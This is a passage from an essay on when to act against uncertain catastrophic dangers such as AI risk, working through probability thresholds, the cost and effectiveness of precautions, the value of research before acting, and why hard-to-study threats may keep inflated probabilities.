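The argument that we should act on a danger because nobody can exclude it also supports opposite actions. Nobody can exclude the possibility that a pause in AI research would prevent a catastrophe, or that it would cause one, perhaps by giving a reckless country the lead. Knowing only that both probabilities are above zero doesn't tell us whether a pause would do more good than harm. Nor can a government guard against every danger it can't exclude. If there are a thousand, each with a precaution that costs 1, a government with a budget of 100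 has to leave out 900 of them, so it needs to know which are more probable.

Deciding whether to act takes evidence about the precaution as well as the danger. If the precaution removes only a fifth of the risk, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it also has a 0.2% chance of causing an equal loss, the threshold rises to 1.5%, because the precaution now costs 3 on average and saves only 200 × p. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.01% then needs evidence that is about 150 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, compared with about 10 times for a precaution that always works and does no harm.

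Evidence of that strength could come from a mechanism that people can test in parts, from early signs that would be surprising if the danger weren't real, or from the record of comparable cases. A commenter on Ngo's post suggests that forecasters name the conditions under which their model would fail. Later events can then count against the model, as they can't against a bare statement that something is possible.

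It may make sense to pay for research before paying for a precaution. In the earlier example, the precaution costs 1 and always works. If a study could show whether the probability is 0.01% or 10%, a finding of 10% would save an average of 99 for someone who would otherwise do nothing, and a finding of 0.01% would save an average of 0.9 for someone who would otherwise take the precaution. This assumes that the danger won't arrive during the study, which is a big assumption for a fast-moving technology.

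Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has noticed that the dangers that most worry specialists in global catastrophe tend to be hard to study. He suggests that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, it may be reasonable for them to give it a probability of something like 10%. If there are ten such threats, the 10% is right, and researchers can determine whether five of them are real, they will probably find that four or five of those are harmless. The other five stay at 10%, so most of the threats left on the list will be there because nobody could analyse them.

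The 10% could still be right. If one in ten threats that seem this alarming at first turns out to be real, 10% is the right probability for the threats still unsettled, provided they don't differ in kind from the rest. But if only one in a thousand turns out to be real, 10% is a hundred times too high, and studying the unsettled threats won't correct it. The best available check is to count how many of the threats that researchers have settled were real.
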